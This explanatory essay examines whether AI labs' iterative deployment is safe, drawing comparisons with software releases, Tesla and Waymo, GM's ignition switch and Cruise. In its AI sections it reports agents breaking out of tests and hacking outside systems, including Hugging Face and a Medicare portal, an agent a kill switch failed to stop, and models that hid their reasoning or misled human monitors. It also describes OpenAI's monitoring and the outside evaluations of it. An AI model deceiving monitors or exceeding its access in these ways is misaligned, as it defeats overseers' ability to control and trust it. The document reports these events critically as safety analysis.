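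Outsiders have little independent evidence about the decisions made before 7 July. METR (2026) reports that two of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June and most of the response to the July outage, the events most relevant to whether standards had slipped.

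METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If each log entry also recorded who saw the incident, whether the work stopped and why it resumed, researchers could compare the responses to similar incidents over time. They would see drift if a lab stopped work after early escapes but let it continue after later ones that were just as serious.

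## When releasing early and fixing later is safe

Many software engineers build reliable products in much the way Robinson criticizes at OpenAI, by fixing problems only once they emerge. For a website or phone app, releasing small changes frequently can be safer than testing a large one for months.

### The case for small, frequent releases

When a team releases 20 changes at once and its website fails, it has to find out which change caused the failure. If it switches off half of the remaining possible causes at a time, it may need five rounds of tests. The search takes longer if two changes work separately but conflict when combined, since 20 changes form 190 pairs. A team that releases one change at a time knows where to look first and can often restore the previous version within minutes.

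Real use also exposes faults that testers miss, because customers use a product far more than testers do. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. A firm that runs 10,000 tests has a 1% chance of seeing it, whereas ten million uses on the day of release would produce about ten cases. The firm can limit the damage by giving the new version to 1% of its customers first, but it will probably take longer to find the fault, which at 100,000 uses a day has about a 10% chance of appearing each day.

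DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that now belongs to Google, has surveyed software workers about their releases for more than a decade. Its 2024 report, *Accelerate State of DevOps*, sorted teams into four groups:

| Group | How often they release | Changes that fail | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Whenever they want, often several times a day | 5% | Less than an hour |
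| High | Between daily and weekly | 20% | Less than a day |
| Medium | Between weekly and monthly | 10% | Less than a day |
| Low | Between monthly and every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The fastest teams can have more failures than slower teams and still spend much less time recovering. A team that makes three releases on each of 260 working days would have about 39 failures a year at a 5% failure rate, and would need less than 39 hours to recover from all of them. A team that releases every three months would have 1.6 failures a year at a 40% failure rate, but would need at least 270 hours.

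These surveys show only a correlation, and an inconsistent one, since the second-fastest group failed twice as often as the third. Good automated tests could explain both the fastest teams' speed and their low failure rate. The teams also reported the figures themselves. More importantly for safety, DORA counts any change that needs an urgent repair as a failure, so a shop that stops taking orders for half an hour counts the same as a leak of medical records. In the same report, teams that used more AI tended to have less stable releases. DORA suspected that AI made it easy to write larger changes, which would fit the argument for small ones.

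### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues for releasing less powerful systems first, so that developers face fewer situations where they have only "one shot to get it right". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do every kind of intellectual work as well as a person.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that this policy depends on how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If that happened, experience with weak systems would teach developers little about the powerful one, so they would have to practise by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019. It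 now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

OpenAI also says that gradual improvement lets society adapt to the technology and give feedback on its risks, in a passage that a commenter on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes. Real use reveals threats, and researchers can then work on safeguards.

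Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He pointed out that it had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so its caution in 2019 did not depend on expecting a sudden jump. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the new account would incline OpenAI to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Iterative deployment doesn't require that default, because a firm can release in small steps and still demand evidence of safety before each step.

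### The conditions for releasing first

Suppose a new version contains a serious fault with probability q, and further tests would catch that fault with probability φ. If the firm releases the version without those tests, the fault does damage h every hour for the t hours it takes to notice and remove it. It also causes a further loss M that no repair can prevent or undo. On average, the tests would save

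q·φ·(h·t + M)

They would also delay the release, at a cost W, and postpone the lessons that the firm could draw from real use, which are worth I. Releasing first is therefore better if

W + I > q·φ·(h·t + M)

The case for iteration is strong when each failure is small (low h) and people see it quickly (low t), can reverse it (M close to zero) and learn something from it about the next version (high I).

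Suppose q is 10%, φ is 50% and a faulty update costs a shop $20,000 an hour. If engineers remove the fault within three hours, it does $60,000 of damage, and tests would save $3,000 on average. The shop should release first if a delay costs more than that. But if nobody noticed the fault for 30 days, the damage would be $14.4 million and tests would save $720,000 on average, so the shop should test first unless a delay would cost more than $720,000.

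As in the spending model, the firm may bear only part of h and M, so a release that benefits the firm can still leave society as a whole worse off.

### How one irreversible failure changes the result

Compare two firms that each make 100 releases. The first firm's releases each risk a fault that costs $1 million. Even if every one of them goes wrong, the total loss is $100 million. Each of the second firm's releases has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, so its expected loss is

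100 × 0.1% × $10 billion = $1 billion

This is at least ten times as much, yet the second firm will probably have the better record. The chance that at least one of its releases ends in disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases it has no losses, while the first firm may have had dozens of embarrassing faults.

The second firm also learns very little. After 100 releases without a disaster, the 3/n rule still gives an upper limit of 3% for the disaster rate, 30 times the true rate. The first firm has had many small failures, which its engineers can study to improve later versions.

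Limited liability makes the problem worse. If the second firm is worth only $1 billion, its own expected loss is about $95 million. Its owners could see their programme as slightly cheaper than the first firm's worst case, even though it is far more dangerous to the public.

### Tesla and Waymo

Car makers cannot undo every harm to road users, so it is hard to release automated driving early and do it safely. Tesla and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took very different approaches to releasing it.

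In the early 2010s Google let employees try a system that drove on motorways while they supervised it. Some napped or used their phones at speed, so Google decided to develop a car that needed no driver instead. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, after years of tests with trained staff in the cars, and has since expanded city by city.

In the same month, Tesla gave selected customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla opened it in November 2022 to everyone in North America who had bought it. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving as it sought wider approval in the European Union. Tesla also operates a robotaxi service, which at first had an employee in each car.

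| | Tesla driver assistance | Tesla robotaxi | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | From October 2020 | From June 2025 | From October 2020 |
| Who uses it | Selected customers, then any buyer | Passengers, starting in Austin, Texas | Passengers, starting in Phoenix, Arizona |
| Who supervises | The customer | An employee in the car at first, with none in some later cars | Nobody in the car, but remote staff can advise it |
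| Published safety evidence | Average miles between crashes | Federal crash reports with many details removed | Mileage, crash data and comparisons in journals |

Tesla's larger fleet gives it more experience but also puts more people at risk from each fault. Suppose a software fault causes one death per 100 million miles. If 3.2 million cars each used the software for 10 miles a day, they would cover 32 million miles daily and have about one death every three days. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drove 150 miles a day would have about one every seven months. If engineers needed 30 days to repair the fault after recognising it, the large fleet would have about ten more deaths in that time, while the small one would probably have none.

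Both companies can repair a whole fleet with a software update. An update can prevent future crashes, but it can't undo the harm from earlier ones.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to demonstrate its safety. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has no fatal crash, the 3/n rule gives the distance it must cover to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse:

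3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also considered the more realistic case in which some deaths occur. A company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, because the margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

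No company can finish such a test before release. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other evidence, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale. Software updates make the requirement even harder to meet. Each major update changes the system, so miles driven with the old version are only partial evidence about the new one. A company that updates its cars every few weeks may never accumulate enough miles with one version.

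Companies do not necessarily have to wait for certainty. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her colleague David Groves estimated that introducing automated cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives in most scenarios than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Some people would die in crashes that a better system would have avoided, but more would be saved from human errors in the meantime, and the cars might improve faster with use. This is a strong argument for early release if the cars really are 10% safer at the start, but a company would struggle to establish that from deaths alone, as the mileage calculation shows.

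Injuries are common enough to give an answer much sooner. Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. The exact percentages are uncertain because Waymo supplied the driving data for both studies and few of its crashes caused serious injury, but the evidence that its cars injure fewer people is quite strong.

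It is still unclear whether Waymo's driverless cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. By September 2025 they had driven about 127 million miles without a driver. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a difference of one death either way could have been chance.

### Investigations, recalls and court findings

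The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla crashes with parked emergency vehicles in 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars to strengthen the warnings meant to keep drivers attentive while they use Autopilot, its simpler assistance system. NHTSA later linked driver misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. In April 2024 it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because some cars had crashed after getting the update.

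NHTSA then opened an investigation into FSD in October 2025, covering 2.88 million cars and 58 reports of traffic violations, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, cars entered junctions on a red light and hit other vehicles.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators want to know whether the system detects when glare or dust has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

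On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed this from the car's records. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three other fatal crashes in which federal filings list Autopilot or FSD as engaged.

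Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency says it will examine the evidence Tesla used to certify that the car met federal safety standards, and how much the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply. Tesla did its own certification, so this review began only once passengers could ride in the car.

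A petitioner has also accused the robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes or injuries among about 1,000 vehicles. The agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026).

Waymo has also had recalls and investigations. It recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025 after some hit gates and chains, and about 3,000 in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin said cars were still passing stopped buses after Waymo tried to fix the fault with an update. In January 2026 a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before striking a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an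 investigation.

A court can establish who was at fault in a particular crash, which an investigation or a recall doesn't do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. In December 2025 a California administrative judge also found that Tesla had misled customers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

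### Why the crash figures are hard to compare

Tesla has claimed that drivers using FSD travel about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. This figure measures the software and an attentive driver together. Suppose the software alone would cause a major collision every 10,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99.8% of these collisions. The car would then have one every 5 million miles. Waymo's figures come from cars with no one in the driving seat, so they are better evidence about the automated system itself.

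The roads and cars differ too. Drivers tend to use assistance where driving is easiest, and they can switch it off when the road gets difficult. Waymo's cars must handle whatever they meet on a trip, but Waymo chooses the cities where they operate. The average American car is older than a Tesla and has fewer safety features, so comparing the two would favour Tesla even if FSD made no difference.

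Federal crash reports cannot settle the matter. Companies that operate driverless cars must report many minor crashes that makers of cars with driver assistance can leave out. In the federal reports, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, whereas Tesla's statistics use five seconds. The reports also omit miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Hill and Parkinson note that redactions limit what the public can learn about Tesla's crashes.

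Waymo has published good evidence of fewer injuries where it operates, while Tesla has not published enough for outsiders to judge FSD. FSD could still be safer than an average driver, but Tesla gave it to a very large number of customers before anyone outside the company could check its safety, and relied on those customers to catch its mistakes. Waymo expanded in smaller steps, which took longer but limited the number of people a bad version could hurt.

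### Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He resigned and published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote in the essay that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Business Times' *Time for trial and error is over*.

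Robinson thinks iterative deployment worked better when models could do less. As models improve, the same kind of failure does more damage. Financial Express' *Not nearly careful enough* quotes his example of rogue agents that work like teams of hackers and hold hospital computers to ransom. He called incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face typical of an industry that works so quickly and flexibly. He also criticised the company's optimism that it could solve each problem as it appeared. He thinks new rules will not be enough unless the culture changes too.

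Robinson wants AI companies to adopt safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, where several independent defences have to fail before anyone is hurt. Defenders of iteration could answer that those industries also learned by trial and error, and Tom's Hardware notes that their methods came out of disasters that killed thousands of people. Aviation could learn this way because each crash, however terrible, left the rest of the world able to investigate it. But Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would be much worse than any single nuclear meltdown. If such a loss is possible, developers cannot count on being able to learn from their first disaster.

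OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Its recent record supports the second claim. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI took these steps in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, as Robinson's criticism would predict, but also because of early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Astra had not yet been linked to any harm.

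### Which conditions frontier models still meet

Most faults in a chatbot are still small. If an update makes it flatter its users or get dates wrong, OpenAI can restore the previous version and study what happened. But one fault in an agent that can attack computer systems can harm many organisations at once. Gradual public release also gives less protection than it used to. OpenAI says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports.

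OpenAI has made failures easier to see. Help Net Security describes software that checks a model's activity at every token, or fragment of text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. That is fast for a human organisation, but 1,000 agents that each act every ten seconds would take 180,000 actions in that time. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, says AI systems can now do so many things that companies struggle to test them in a controlled way (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026)).

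A model that hid its actions could go unnoticed for much longer. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its safeguards. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking, among other things, whether OpenAI would detect a model secretly working against it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one researcher complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Until Apollo publishes its results, outsiders have little basis for assuming that OpenAI would detect such a model quickly.

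Frontier models meet the reversibility condition least well. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers if the switch works, but Robinson cites a recent incident in which a switch failed to stop an agent. A lab cannot take back a model's weights once a thief has copied them, and it cannot make stolen data secret again.

It is less clear whether one model's failures help developers anticipate the next model's. When OpenAI let staff use its long-running model, they discovered failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that this reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The discovery is good evidence that limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. But the failures were new, so years of experience with earlier models had not been enough to predict them. This casts doubt on the assumption that AI improves smoothly enough for developers to prepare for each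 system by using the one before it.

Frontier labs can therefore keep releasing ordinary product changes early. The conditions that make early release safe hold much less well when a lab first uses a model with a dangerous new ability or gives agents more freedom, so in those cases it should require evidence of safety before going ahead.

How much delay this justifies depends on the worst plausible outcome, on which Robinson and his opponents differ most. The middle estimate was that a one-month delay would lose Anthropic $1.7 billion in revenue. If the worst outcome was a $10 billion accident, an extra month of testing would have to reduce its probability by 17 percentage points to be worth that much. For a $1 trillion disaster, a reduction of 0.17 points would be enough. Critics of catastrophe predictions object that nobody can verify or disprove them, and no lab can measure a difference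 of 0.17 points. But a lab that releases early is estimating that the risk is smaller than that, which it cannot verify either.

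## Whether bad news reaches those who decide

A manager who releases a product early relies on staff to report what goes wrong. An engineer's warning about a fault may have to pass through several people before it reaches someone who can stop the work, and any of them may unintentionally fail to pass it on.

### Where a warning gets lost

Suppose an engineer at a car company sees a prototype's brakes fail once during a test. She may record the fault as minor because the brakes worked on the next attempt. If she treats it as serious, the brake team and the software team may each assume the other is dealing with it. Her manager has to fit ten teams' problems on one page, so "the brakes failed" becomes "an intermittent braking issue". Anyone along the way may also keep quiet for fear of being blamed for a delay.

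Small losses at each step add up. If a warning has to go through five people and each passes it on 80% of the time, its chance of reaching the top is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A second, independent route of the same length would raise this to 55%. A route with only one person in between would deliver the warning 80% of the time.

A warning that reaches the top may be much weaker by the time it arrives. If an engineer puts the chance of a fatal accident at 9% and four successive summaries each reduce the figure by a third, the chief executive reads 1.8%, about a fifth of the original estimate. In the spending model, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss spends $32 million on safety work when it judges the danger correctly and nothing when its estimate is five times too low.

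Even an accurate warning that arrives in time can fail to change a decision, as the Thiokol engineers found the night before Challenger's launch.

### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, defines psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". These risks include admitting a mistake, asking a basic question and disagreeing with the boss. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and discuss their errors.

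*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), an earlier study by Edmondson, compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. Units with better leadership and working relationships tended to have more of them, although Edmondson had expected the best-run units to have the fewest. A researcher who did not know the error rates then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The more open units generally had higher rates of detected errors.

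Edmondson argued that nurses in the open units were more willing to report errors, while those elsewhere hid them for fear of punishment. The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors really occurred, so some of the open units may have made more mistakes. But the study is a good reason not to reward managers simply for a low number of reported incidents, because they can lower that number by making staff afraid to report.

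A firm can estimate what share of faults its staff report by planting harmless ones in a test system. If staff report 12 of 20 planted faults, their reporting rate is 60%, and 30 reports of real faults would suggest that about 50 exist. The estimate of 50 will be too low if people report planted faults more readily than real ones, for example because a real one would delay a launch.

When a company expects everyone to work fast, employees can find it harder to report problems, even if nobody threatens them. Many early warnings turn out to be false alarms, so an employee who has to justify every delay may wait for proof before speaking up, and by then the product may be on sale.

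### GM's ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because their ignition switches turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, disabling the power steering, power brakes and airbags.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His team interviewed over 230 witnesses. Valukas told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that GM's engineers had known about the stalls since the Cobalt went into production but did not consider them a safety issue. The engineers investigating in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags. They treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" problem, according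 to GM Authority (2014).

With that label in place, GM did not think it had a safety defect, so its committees debated whether each possible repair was worth the money. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a March 2005 presentation that listed two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

GM's message to dealers also became weaker. In February 2005 GM told them that the engine could stall and that they should advise customers to remove unnecessary items from their key rings. A bulletin that December avoided the word "stall". Steven Oakley, who worked on the bulletin, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he thought his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

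Other staff did speak plainly. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a 2014 hearing, quotes an employee whose Chevrolet Impala shut off in October 2005 when she hit a pothole at 45 mph. She called it a serious safety problem and wrote, "I am thinking big recall." GM announced a recall of that model in June 2014.

Many committees considered the Cobalt's switch, but Valukas could not identify anyone who had been responsible for a decision. Mary Barra, who became GM's chief executive in January 2014, described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others.

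Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the original switch although it was far below GM's own specification, made the fault harder to trace. In 2006 he authorised a stronger switch without changing the part number, and investigators could not understand why cars from the 2008 model year onwards had such different accident records. When GM's safety engineers asked him about the switch, he told them he had never changed it. He later told Valukas's team that he did not remember the change, according to Fortune (2014).

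By 2011 GM knew that airbags were repeatedly failing to inflate in Cobalts, and its outside lawyers had warned that it could have to pay punitive damages. GM's general counsel and chief executives still did not know about the ignition switch. ACC Docket, a publication for company lawyers, suggests that junior lawyers usually stick to the normal chain of command unless they are almost certain a problem exists. That is a poor rule for rare but deadly faults, because lawyers may not be certain until several people have died.

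In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt took two ignition switches apart and found that they differed. GM took another ten months to recall the car. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). The fund accepted 9.2% of the claims it received.

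Valukas found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld information about the Cobalt that they considered important for safety. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objects that car makers had already issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling and that GM had lost a court case over stalling. If so, it is hard to see how a whole company could sincerely regard stalling as an inconvenience. Individual engineers may still have seen it that way, especially those who thought drivers could steer safely without power assistance.

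Government supervision did not make up for GM's failures. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes opportunities missed by the road safety regulator, which had its own data on the cars.

After the report, 15 employees left GM. The company added 35 safety investigators and started a programme to encourage staff to report dangers. Diana DeGette, a member of Congress, told Barra that a source close to GM had said the dismissals made employees more afraid of losing their jobs. GM could reduce that fear by punishing people who conceal a fault but not those who admit causing one.

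### What Cruise told regulators

At Cruise, a self-driving company that GM mostly owned, bad news reached senior managers within hours but did not reach all the regulators who needed it. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

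Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with officials after the accident. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October, including senior leaders and some of those who briefed the officials. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the accident, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

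| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA | Full video, with connection problems, and a copy within hours | Nothing in the meeting |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, with connection problems | Nothing in the meeting |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video several times, without problems | Confirmed it when an official asked |
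| California Public Utilities Commission | A copy of the video on 19 October | Reported that the car pulled over, but not that it dragged her |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her | Nothing at the time |

The Cruise employee who called the utilities commission on 3 October says he offered to show the video, but the official he spoke to does not remember any offer.

Information also failed to spread within Cruise. Two of the four employees who briefed the city officials had never seen the full video. One described the moment the car started moving again as a "jolt of lightning". The first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and nobody had told the paralegal who filed the second one to add it. Cruise included it in the third report after GM urged the company to be more thorough.

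Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, insisted on approving any video or statement for the press. He and other leaders focused on correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident. When safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Yet Quinn Emanuel concluded that neither they nor the chief legal officer had been actively engaged in the company's response to regulators. Vogt later wrote that someone must have made a bad judgement call and that he wanted to know how it had happened.

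The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators.

That last finding deserves some caution because Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients, and the firm did not interview the regulators. It also could not determine from computer records which video the DMV had seen. After the DMV meeting, one employee wrote that Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask" about the movement. This suggests that at least one person saw an advantage in the DMV not asking, though it does not prove that Cruise planned to hide anything.

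Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions. Vogt left the company, and nine others left in December, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams. Cruise also created a chief safety officer position. Such an officer might have argued more effectively for grounding the fleet, but could not have overruled Vogt without the authority to stop operations.

### Exit agreements and legal protection at AI labs

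In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman said that he had not known about the threat to employees' shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back shares. He may have signed them without noticing the clause. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit documents and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where both sides had made that promise.

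A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. An employee who has $2 million in shares and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing them for speaking publicly faces an expected loss of $200,000, and many people would give up more than that to avoid the risk. OpenAI's change removed one penalty, but employees could still fear for their jobs or their reputation in a small industry.

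In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal.

California has partly filled this gap. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has forbidden frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the person who filed a report monthly updates on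 the company's response, and inform their directors and officers every quarter.

This protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who saw agents breaking out of a test might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could protect a report of illegal conduct. The AI law protects disclosures to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would give AI workers federal protection.

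A company that protects its staff may still be slow to tell people that its systems may have harmed them. OpenAI was slow to inform Australia about an intrusion into the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A delay like this may mean that staff took a long time to understand what had happened, or that leaders understood it and waited. A record of when the first employee noticed, when a senior manager learned of it and when the company contacted the government would help show which happened.

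California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. That could be too long for an intrusion into a foreign government's system, because the government may need to fix the weakness that allowed the intrusion or preserve its records sooner.

### Staff accounts in November 2026

Employees who do not trust internal channels may speak to journalists instead. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). In internal tests, the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for human monitors.

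Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that those executives would put profits first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began during training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had said clearly that it might slow down or hold models back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither spokesperson disputed that their company's staff are worried.

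Anonymity lets people disclose things that could get them fired. But readers usually cannot tell whether several anonymous sources saw the same failed test separately or heard about it from one colleague. An anonymous source also risks less by exaggerating. When former employees criticise a company under their own names, as Robinson did after resigning from OpenAI, readers can more easily judge what they could have known.

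Readers cannot tell how common a view is from the number of sources who express it. Suppose 25 worried employees at a company of 5,000 speak to a reporter. If each worried employee had a 5% chance of doing so, about 500 people are worried, or 10% of the staff. If the chance was 1%, about 2,500 are worried, or half the staff. The Axios sources also included people outside the two companies, which makes it even harder to estimate what percentage of employees share their views.

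Public statements support part of what the sources said. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Amodei had called for a slower pace. So the general warning had reached senior leadership, at least at Anthropic. Executives could still have missed warnings from particular tests, or heard them and judged the danger smaller than their staff did.

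Six days after the Axios article, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training. The employees' concerns may have influenced him, but the company may already have been planning the delay.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, saying that Americans deserve to hear directly from these employees. At public hearings, lawmakers could ask each witness what they saw and whom they told, but employees with the most to lose might not come forward. An outside organisation could reach more of them with an anonymous survey asking everyone who works on a model whether they have seen a serious danger, whether they reported it and what happened next.

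## What has made fast-moving firms slow down

Some employees of AI firms have put their names to criticism of the pace of development. After AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it within hours.

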